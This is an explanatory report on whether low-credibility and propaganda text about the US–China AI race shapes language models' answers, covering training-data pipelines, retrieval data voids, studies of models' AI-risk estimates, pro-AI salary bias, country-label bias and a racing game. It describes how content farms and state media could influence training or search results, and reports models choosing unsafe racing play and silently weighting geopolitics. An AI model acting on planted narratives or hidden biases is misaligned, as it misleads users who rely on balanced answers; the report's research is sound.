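# How low-credibility writing about the AI race affects what language models say about AI competition, risk and rivals

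## How web text becomes a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train these models on trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Many people now ask the models questions they would once have typed into a search engine, including some about the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Much has been written about that competition online, part of it by low-credibility sources, meaning outlets that independent raters score as unreliable. These outlets still publish some true things.

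Low-credibility writing about the AI race may shift what models say about who leads in AI, how dangerous the technology is and what rival states want. It may also spread the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that one side must win. A model could pick up this frame even from articles whose facts are all correct. Whether either happens depends on what developers do with web text before, during and after training. Suppose a content farm, a site that mass-produces cheap, often copied or machine-written articles to earn traffic, publishes one headlined "China has already won the AI race", and forty other sites copy it within a week.

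### From web page to training set

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pretrain a model on it for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to train it for that role. They then connect the model to other software, often including web search. The invented article can affect the model's answers through training or through search, and the obstacles differ between the two.

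A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, must first fetch the article. Most developers use a crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. These figures don't show what developers trained on, because a publisher that bans crawlers may still license its archive, and older crawls still contain its earlier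 articles.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a related drift in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset built from Common Crawl. Among English pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steep rise since late 2024 came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers, rather than from a surge in new propaganda. The figures also depend on which outlets are labeled as controlled. The 2025 labels include the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America. Under the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media of every type made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages.

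Developers filter the pages after the crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents this step in unusual detail. Olmo's developers used simple rules to cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.8 billion. The rules drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages not in English. None of the rules checks whether a page is true, so the invented article passes unless its site is already on the blocklist or its text contains stock spam phrases.

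Removing duplicates reduces the article's forty copies to one if they match word for word. Deleting exact duplicates cut the Olmo collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A second pass removed near-identical pages, including those that differ only in a header or footer, and a last pass for repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents. But the method compares wording, so if each of the forty sites had a chatbot paraphrase the story first, most of the versions could stay in.

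Other datasets show how many duplicates web text contains and how many can remain after filtering. For *CuraWeb* (2026), deleting exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and the 118 million state media articles that Li and colleagues extracted would fall to 58 million without the repeats. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that repetition increases memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a passage nearly word for word. *Olmo 3*, however, cites evidence that a high copy count is a weak sign of good quality. That may hold for the web as a whole, but content farms copy text for reasons other than its quality.

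The surviving copy then gets a quality score. Olmo's scoring program learned to recognize quality from collections of chatbot conversations and question-and-answer text, so a page scores well if it reads like a helpful reply, whether or not it is accurate. The developers use the scores to decide how often a page appears in training. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. A calm explainer containing a false claim could therefore appear seven times, even though a breathless page making the same claim would probably be removed.

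Some developers try to score accuracy. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) rates every document for factual accuracy, among other things. *CORTEX* (2026) lists two well-known open datasets, C4 and DCLM, as having no such check, and Olmo's filtering closely follows DCLM's. An accuracy check might catch a wrong chip count, but it is much less clear how it would score a prediction about 2028.

### Training, and the way around it

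During pretraining, the model adjusts its internal settings to predict the text better. Olmo 3's main training mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, so a single article of a thousand tokens is only about one part in six billion. The number of differently worded pages that repeat or contradict a claim could matter more. The model learns that sentences like the headline occur and what text tends to surround them, rather than storing the headline as a fact. This might later allow it to discount a claim typical of junk sites.

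Post-training can weaken the effect by rewarding careful, balanced answers on contested politics, or strengthen it if the people or programs rating the answers favor those that assume AI development is a race. Researchers disagree about whether geopolitical slant in models comes mainly from web text or from post-training.

Retrieval, which means looking up web pages while answering, bypasses nearly all of these filters, so an article published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon. Protection depends on good search ranking and a supply of better pages. It fails in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the results. Critics accuse the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites, of exploiting data voids. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined also use robots.txt to turn away ChatGPT-User,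 the agent that fetches pages during ChatGPT conversations.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the retrieval effect. They asked four models about 251 disputed territories, in several languages, and supplied state media articles to answer from. Answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models were given. Agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of factuality, fell in 8 of 16 setups and rose in 2. When the researchers supplied Wikipedia text instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 setups, though that comparison favours Wikipedia because it was also the answer key. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

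### Four kinds of text

"Propaganda and clickbait" covers at least four things, and they differ in who pays, who writes and how easily a filter could spot them.

Content-farm copy, like the invented article, exists to earn traffic, and its producers may not care who is winning.

State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. In September 2026 the Russian state agency Sputnik ran *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*, tagged with the name of the Chinese newspaper Global Times. It cited Chinese experts for the view that containing China is the shared aim of Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't. An accuracy check can test little in the article, because it reports an opinion and attributes it.

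Paid advocacy looks like independent opinion, and sponsors have used it to promote more than one position on AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified over 80 influencers who were likely paid to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including some that defended chip sales to China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relayed a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a group whose campaign reportedly paid influencers to warn about China's progress. The articles that such posts promote can enter an open web crawl even if the posts themselves never do.

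People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, also relayed the American magazine WIRED's investigation in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), because the reporting suited state media. The kind of source does not determine whether a claim is true, and a filter that deleted everything from People's Daily would also delete this account of WIRED's reporting.

The remaining category is sincere analysis that other informed people dispute. It passes quality filters easily, so its influence on models is easy to overlook. A September 2026 Associated Press report, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI*, described the two countries as continuing to race to develop more powerful models. A model that talks about AI as a race may have learned to do so from ordinary journalism rather than clickbait, and any study that blames clickbait has to rule this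 out.

### Which claims can be false

A strategic claim is a statement about AI competition, AI risk or a rival's aims or abilities. Some can be checked, such as how many advanced chips a country has or how its best model scores on a test. Others are forecasts, such as who will lead in 2028. Others are framings or value judgements, such as whether AI development is a race at all and whether winning it matters.

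The invented headline mixes all three. As a statement about present capabilities, it is poorly supported. Chan and Castillo reported that the United States had outpaced China in model capabilities and research, but that China was catching up quickly, and they quoted one scholar who called the gap "narrow and fragile". The word "won" also implies that the lead will last, which is a forecast. Nobody can mark a forecast false before its date arrives, but people can judge it overconfident. Over many forecasts, they can also measure calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.

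Whether there is an "AI race" is disputed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government priorities lead Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. If so, the question of who is winning has no single answer. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, question how real the race is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that it may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Describing AI competition as a race can thus help create one. A model's answer could go wrong by presenting one side of this dispute as settled, which calling the race framing "false" would not capture.

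### When an answer counts as a stated belief

To tell whether text has changed what a model says, researchers need to know what the model said before. A single reply is unreliable evidence, so the useful measure is the model's stated belief, the answer it gives consistently when the question is reworded. The term implies nothing about an inner mental state.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' probability estimates varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording the prompt moved the estimates by about 0.12, and by 0.22 for one model, Llama. A model could therefore put a risk at 10% one day and 20% the next even if nothing has changed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent stances on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English.

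Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a stricter test. They put 16 differently built prompts to models about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From the replies the researchers inferred one number per case, *z*, between 0 and 1, and treated it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j* their model is

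logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

where *a*ⱼ is the decision, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and αⱼ and βⱼ set the threshold and sharpness of the response. If the model's replies hang together, *z* inferred from some of them should predict the rest. For the most capable models it did, ranking cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less coherent.

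That is decent evidence that a capable model can have a stated belief worth measuring, and that averaging the probabilities it states across rewordings of a question is a fair way to measure it. The method assumes a question with a yes-or-no answer, so it would suit questions about chip counts and forecasts. No outcome would settle "Is it a race?", so researchers would need to look at how often a model describes AI development as a race unprompted.

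### What would have to be true

For clickbait about an AI race to influence models in the suspected way, all of the following must hold:

1. The text exists in bulk.
2. Enough of it gets through crawling, filtering and the removal of duplicates to enter training.
3. Training on it changes the answers that models give.
4. Models do not discount it because of where it comes from.
5. The change survives post-training.

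A page retrieved through search can influence a model's answer without meeting the second, third or fifth condition, but only for as long as the page keeps appearing in search results.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of AI-race clickbait on what models say. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect, only as a possibility, in which competing narratives about the war in Ukraine enter training data and shape models' answers. The nearest work on AI is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which used a single English prompt and warns that "model outputs are not beliefs". It says published risk estimates in the training data might explain the figure, and suggests testing whether models that never saw those estimates still give it.

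Researchers could apply the same design to clickbait by training two models on the same data, with the AI-race clickbait removed from one set, and comparing their answers across many rewordings of each question. Most researchers cannot afford to do this at full scale. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence comes from smaller experiments, most of which test one of the five conditions at a time.

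## What models say about AI risk, AI's importance and rival states

Four studies from 2026 give the most useful numbers on what models say about AI's dangers, its economic value and rival states. None of them changed the text that a model learned from, so they mostly describe models' answers rather than test whether AI-race clickbait influenced them. Some of the details give clues about causes.

### A risk of about 10%

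In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, surveyed 241 models from 33 developers for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a comparably lasting and severe loss of human power, using wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% confidence range for its estimate, picked the most likely main cause from four options and added a short explanation. Kauk ran every query five times without web access, so the answers came from the models' training.

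The models' median answer was 10.0%. Apart from the lowest and highest 5%, their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Researchers had been much more divided in the 2023 survey, which put this question to 1,321 of them. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and without the lowest and highest 5%, their estimates still ran from 0% to 70%.

This comparison may make the models look more unanimous than they are. A model learns from the writing of many people, so its answer may resemble an average, and averages vary less than individual opinions. Kauk also averaged each model's five replies before making the comparison. It might be fairer to compare the models with averages from different groups of people, which can differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the question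 before the event.

Newer models agree more closely on the risk, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points among those released since March 5, 2026, compared with 5.5 among those released earlier. The average estimate hardly changed with release date, but estimates rose with price, from 7.0% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one costing $16. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but a joint test for differences between regions was not significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.069).

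When asked for the main cause of such a catastrophe, models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and an AI race in 10%. They almost never chose organizational failures or malicious use. The 10% figure is weak evidence about whether models frame AI development as a race, because a model could describe it as a contest that the United States must win without predicting that the contest will end in extinction. The options also overlap, although each model had to pick only one. In Kauk's prompt, the race option covers competition that pushes companies to deploy unsafe AI, and a system deployed too early could then escape control.

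### Are the models repeating polls?

Kauk suspects that developers' choices in post-training influenced the answers. He also suspects that the models are repeating published estimates, partly because a keyword count found references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. That count is a poor guide to how many answers depend on polls, because it would include an explanation that mentions only that experts disagree and miss one that reuses a poll result without citing it.

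The numbers fit the idea only loosely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 survey, the median answer to Kauk's exact question was 5%. A model that had memorized that result should answer 5%, or perhaps 16% if it had memorized the mean. A separate group of 661 researchers answered a different question, about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

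A model could also have picked up the 10% figure elsewhere. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats a finding from the 2022 survey that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The finding measures how many respondents met a threshold, not the risk itself, but a model could still associate 10% with AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for the probability of such a catastrophe, collects further estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes roughly 10 percentage points of extinction risk this century to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk 10% to 20%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AI's contribution at about 3 percentage points. The estimates range from under 0.01%, from the AI researcher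 Yann LeCun, to 70%, from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

So many figures have been published that almost any answer between 3% and 25% would match one of them. The echo explanation is plausible, but such a match does little to support it. A simple check would be to put both survey questions to the same models. If their estimates doubled from the first question to the second, as the researchers' median did, that would be some evidence that they were reproducing survey results. It would not be proof, because the questions differ in meaning and a model might answer them differently without reproducing the surveys.

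A different prompt might have produced a very different figure, as happens with people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events.

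The polls that models may be repeating aren't clickbait. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the group tried to limit bias in its survey. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers individually and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else, 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a critic of the survey, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined to take part and argued that questions like the survey's promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

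So the 10% figure may well show published text shaping what models say about AI risk, even if low-credibility sources played no part. Clickbait could also have pushed the figure up or down, but Kauk's data can't separate its effect from the effects of polls, books and interviews.

### Higher estimates for anything called AI

Models also seem to make more optimistic predictions about things with AI in their name. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

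The researchers first asked language models for top-five lists of investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. The researchers don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear on such a list. Their prompts also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and AI is a defensible answer in 2026.

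The next experiment compared the models' salary estimates with wage records that US employers must file with the Department of Labor when they hire certain foreign workers. The researchers took 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles from these records and matched them with 1,002 other jobs by occupation code, state, industry, year and wage level. The models overestimated salaries by an average of 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

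To rule out the possibility that the models were responding to other differences between the AI jobs and their matches, the researchers swapped the titles in 495 pairs of jobs. A model estimated the pay for each job under both titles, with the same occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. The AI title alone raised the estimate by 10.17%, while the AI jobs' recorded wages were only 2.66% higher than those of their matches.

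The first of those figures is more reliable than the second. The records give the prevailing wage, an official going rate for an occupation and area, which can be well below what the employer pays. Because the researchers matched jobs on occupation, state and wage level, the records could hardly have shown a large premium for AI titles, whatever AI specialists actually earn. The swap does show that the title changes the estimate, but it is harder to judge whether a 10% increase is too much.

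The third experiment avoids this problem because it used actual counts. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials US college programs awarded in a year. Compared with similar computing programs, they overestimated the numbers for AI programs by a further 28% (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). For programs with a record from the previous year, the extra overestimate was about 15%, so part of the effect may come from models guessing too high for new programs with no track record. The effect was in the same direction for all 11 models in both the salary and the degree experiments, though results from models that share training data aren't independent.

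Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for models' enthusiasm about AI. Public discussion associates AI with growth, and developers tell models that they are AI assistants. People may also reward ambitious answers during post-training. Text written by models could then add to the enthusiasm on the web. The researchers tested none of these explanations. However, the instructions for the top-five lists never described the model as an AI, so models can produce AI-heavy lists without that reminder in the prompt.

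If web text is responsible, content farms are only one possible source, since recruiters, university marketing departments and business reporters also write about AI as the field with a future. The title swap shows that the title in the prompt affects the model's output, but it doesn't show what in training caused the association.

### Who supports the policy

Researchers can use the same kind of swap to study how models treat rival states. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) described an international policy to a model, added a sentence naming one supporter, and asked for a score from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). One policy would create a shared customs platform to simplify export paperwork for smaller businesses, and the other would create a shared platform where public agencies exchange alerts about cyberattacks. The supporter was the United States, the European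 Union, China or Russia, and everything else stayed the same. In half of the runs, the model also had to justify its score.

The mean scores for the two policies together were:

| Model | Reply | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
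| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini gave clearly lower scores to policies that China or Russia supported. DeepSeek, the only model from a Chinese developer, gave policies about the same score whichever of the four supporters backed them. When it had to explain its scores, they fell by 23.3 points for Chinese support and 33.3 for Russian support, compared with about 10 points for the other two supporters. Gemini's scores for Chinese and Russian support rose by 19.4 and 16.0 points when it had to explain them.

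DeepSeek's view of a China-backed policy depended heavily on whether it had to give reasons. This makes it hard to identify a stated belief, meaning an answer that stays the same across rewordings. A study of clickbait that always asked for reasons, or never did, could find or miss an effect because of that choice alone.

Chupilkin's experiment was small, with ten replies for each combination of model, policy, supporter and format, or 640 in all. The repeated replies show how much a model's answer to the same prompt varies, but the experiment covered only two policies, and the models might treat a third quite differently. Every prompt named a supporter, so the gap could be a penalty for China and Russia, a bonus for the United States and the EU, or some of each. The models' justifications suggest both. DeepSeek wrote that "EU support adds credibility", and GPT-5 wrote that "Russia's backing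 may create geopolitical trust concerns". All four models are from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found a related effect in a much larger experiment on older models. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, under prompts that named different authors or none, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Compared with naming no author, agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. On international politics, it fell by 14% in Grok 2 and under 3% in OpenAI's o3-mini.

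### When is it reasonable to distrust a supporter?

A lower score for a policy that China supports isn't necessarily a mistake. Support from an interested party is evidence against a policy if that party would back a harmful version more readily than a harmless one. For example, agencies that use a shared platform to report cyberattacks reveal weaknesses in public systems. A government with its own hacking operations would have a reason to want access, and Chupilkin's short description doesn't specify who gets it. Support can also affect whether a policy works, since some countries might refuse to join a platform that Russia backs.

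By this standard, Claude's scores are easier to defend than Gemini's. When Claude gave only a number, it rated the customs platform 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and 1 point lower with Russian support. For the cyberattack platform, the gaps were about 27 points for China and 29 for Russia, so they were largest where a hostile participant could do the most damage. Gemini rated the customs platform 27.5 points lower with Chinese support and 48.5 points lower with Russian support, and the risks of handling export paperwork don't seem to justify the 48.5-point gap.

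Some of the reasoning went beyond the prompt. GPT-5's answer cited the risk of countries becoming dependent on a China-supported customs system, but the prompt mentioned only China's support for the policy, not any role in building or running the platform. The argument about hacking applies to the United States too, since it also conducts cyber espionage, yet American support came with scores at or near the top in every row of the table. Chupilkin accepts that trust between states can matter for a policy, but objects that a model may factor it in without being asked and without disclosing how much weight it carries.

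A country label can also change a score for reasons that have little to do with trust. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to uphold the One-China principle, so the statement didn't fit its author. On the war in Gaza, the same model's agreement was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly lower for those attributed to Americans, a pattern that general hostility to China wouldn't produce.

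In other cases a low score is correct. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models two national accounts of the same historical event and asked which was right. When the researchers swapped the country labels on the two accounts, the models often answered that both were incorrect or misleading. For events involving the United States and China, Llama 4 Maverick gave this answer 5% of the time without labels and 76% of the time with swapped labels. The researchers suggest that the models may have been confused, but an account labelled with the wrong country is misleading.

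Salnikov and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini chose the American account of US–China events 81% of the time even when the prompt didn't name either account's country. Removing the names of countries and outlets from a prompt would therefore not remove every slant.

These experiments show that a country's name can change a model's answer. A model could have learned to react this way from careful reporting on Russian and Chinese hacking, from clickbait about the same subject, or from the ratings and safety rules used in post-training. DeepSeek's penalty for Chinese support is evidence against the idea that models side with their developer's country. Comparing models before and after post-training is a better way to narrow down the remaining explanations.

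### Playing an AI race

Another way to study attitudes to racing is to have models race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used a game in which each player runs an AI company. Every round, both companies choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each also earns a payoff that depends on both choices:

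| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. The danger comes last. A winner may suffer a setback that wipes out the prize and everything it has earned. If *n* of its *T* rounds were Unsafe, the chance of this is

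*q* = *p*ₘₐₓ · *n* / *T*

where *p*ₘₐₓ is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90, depending on the version of the game. A company that finishes behind faces no setback and keeps its round payoffs.

Playing Unsafe earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does, but the best strategy for the whole race is less obvious. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, *p*ₘₐₓ is 0.90 and the rival always plays Safe. A company that also always plays Safe earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. One that always plays Unsafe would win the whole prize but has a 90% chance of losing everything, so its expected total is only about 12. One that plays Unsafe exactly once finishes half a step ahead with a 10% risk of a setback, and its expected total is about 99. These totals would change if the rival retaliated. But a player has to do some arithmetic to see that a little Unsafe play can be good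 strategy even at the highest risk.

Each model played against a copy of itself, and Pham and colleagues compared the results with data from 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

The rates of Unsafe play suggest that Gemini models are keen on racing and GPT-5-nano is cautious only if the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in just one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and older. Across 685 test outputs, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up single-round payoffs perfectly, but it was right only 22.2% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move and 16.7% of the time on expected payoffs. A model that makes these errors could choose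 Safe or Unsafe for reasons unrelated to the risk. The check shows little about how well Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models follow the game. They may follow it easily, but their rates of Unsafe play don't establish that.

Superficial changes also affected Qwen's play. The researchers set the same game in different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, without changing the rules. Six of the stories led to different play from a neutral version of the game when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.

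Larger models played differently depending on how the prompt described the company's executive. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's risk tolerance, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. If a sentence in the prompt can move a model from nearly always Safe to nearly always Unsafe, its rate of Unsafe play without that sentence is weak evidence that training gave it a settled attitude.

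Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every decision in the low-risk version and on almost none in the high-risk version, so its overall rate of 33% describes neither. The model appears to have responded to the stated odds, as one would hope from a player that understands the game, and its choices are little guide to whether it favors racing.

The prompt sets up the race, so even perfect play wouldn't show whether a model would describe AI development as a race unprompted. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas people worry that a setback in real AI development would also hurt others. The researchers compared finished models without varying their training data, so the differences between GPT-5-nano and Gemini could come from pretraining, post-training or arithmetic ability.

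### Similar answers, different histories

Models can give the same answer for different reasons. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which post-training amplified imbalances of opinion in the corpus. Preferences could also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Models with similar preferences sometimes responded differently to attempts to change those preferences, so a correction that works on one model may not work on another that gives the same answer.

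Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes a count of models that agree harder to interpret. If developers distilled some of Kauk's 241 models from others, a model could give a 10% risk estimate without having been trained on any poll, interview or clickbait article about the subject. It would have learned the figure from another model's outputs, and the text that first produced the figure could be in the training data of a model several distillations earlier. Distillation might partly explain the growing agreement among newer models, though Kauk's data can't confirm this.

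GPT-5 scored policies about 14 points lower when they were presented as having Chinese support rather than American support. That gap could have come from good journalism, content farms or the people who rated the model's answers. Researchers can't tell which by varying the prompt, however many models they test. They need to trace particular text into a model's training, or change the text and train the model again.

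## Who produces writing about an AI race, and how much of it is unreliable

To trace text into a model's training, researchers need to know roughly what exists and who produced it. Journalists and research groups have documented several large producers of unreliable material about world politics. Most of this material is video, and very little is about AI.

### Shadow Play

The closest thing to AI-race propaganda in these investigations is a network of YouTube channels that praised Chinese technology over American. *Shadow Play* (2023), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes at least 30 channels with more than 4,500 videos, just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The channels began publishing around mid-2022. Many of their videos were essays that argued a case with an AI-generated voiceover and supporting pictures and clips.

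The network's main messages included claims that China was winning both the technology war with the United States and the competition for rare earths and other critical minerals. The network also claimed that the United States was heading for collapse and that the dollar was weak. Some videos claimed that China had produced a one-nanometer chip without a lithography machine, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. At the time, the most advanced chips on the market were labeled "3 nanometers". None of the six messages ASPI lists mentions AI, although AI depends on advanced chips.

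ASPI thought the operator probably spoke Mandarin and could be a company acting with some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement. The operator's behavior didn't closely match that of any state operation ASPI knew of. Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds* adds that the researchers traced much of the content to stories in China's state-controlled news media. If those stories were written articles, a web crawler could have collected them without accessing YouTube.

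ASPI reported the network to YouTube on December 7, 2023, and by the next day YouTube had removed 19 channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behavior and nine for spam. Removing a channel doesn't delete copies that a crawler or another site has already made. ASPI also warned that influence operations in general can contaminate the data used to train language models, but it did not claim to have found that Shadow Play had done so.

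### Cheap geopolitics

Video generators have since made this kind of operation easier to run. In *The Infinite Slop Machine*, Neylan, Nazari and colleagues identified at least 29 coordinated YouTube channels that published over 7,300 videos between March and December 2025, with each channel posting about two a day. The operators relied mainly on InVideo, a tool that produces narrated videos automatically. The standard video had an AI voice over stock footage, a clickbait title, and a thumbnail of an AI-generated politician pulling an exaggerated face.

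The same story often appeared on several channels. In March 2026, three channels posted videos on three consecutive days, with nearly identical titles, saying that Toronto was building NATO's GlobalEye surveillance plane. Other videos said Hungary was leaving the European Union to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Some reported clashes between Philippine and Malaysian warships, which both navies denied. The channels aimed at Canadians generally made the United States and Europe look weak, and Canada and China look strong. The researchers couldn't tell whether the operators wanted money or influence, and found no conclusive link to a state.

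DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, describes 26 more channels, in English and Russian, in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*. Their operators mixed summaries of real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv. Video descriptions on at least one channel still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. Several channels switched together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab thinks this pattern fits operators who test which topics draw the most engagement. Such operators would presumably switch to videos about AI if that topic drew more viewers than the war.

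The evidence on earnings is patchy. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but couldn't determine whether the channels received any of the revenue. Maldita.es' *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026) describes Spanish-language videos that mostly impersonated the political scientist John Mearsheimer. As of February 11, 2026, those channels had no visible income from YouTube, perhaps because their owners were still building an audience. But *Trump's India Tariff Spells Payday For YouTube's AI, Deepfake Creators* (Rebelo and Alphonso, 2025) found creators earning advertising money from fake clips of world leaders discussing the tariff war. YouTube terminated 20 channels after Rebelo and Alphonso reported them.

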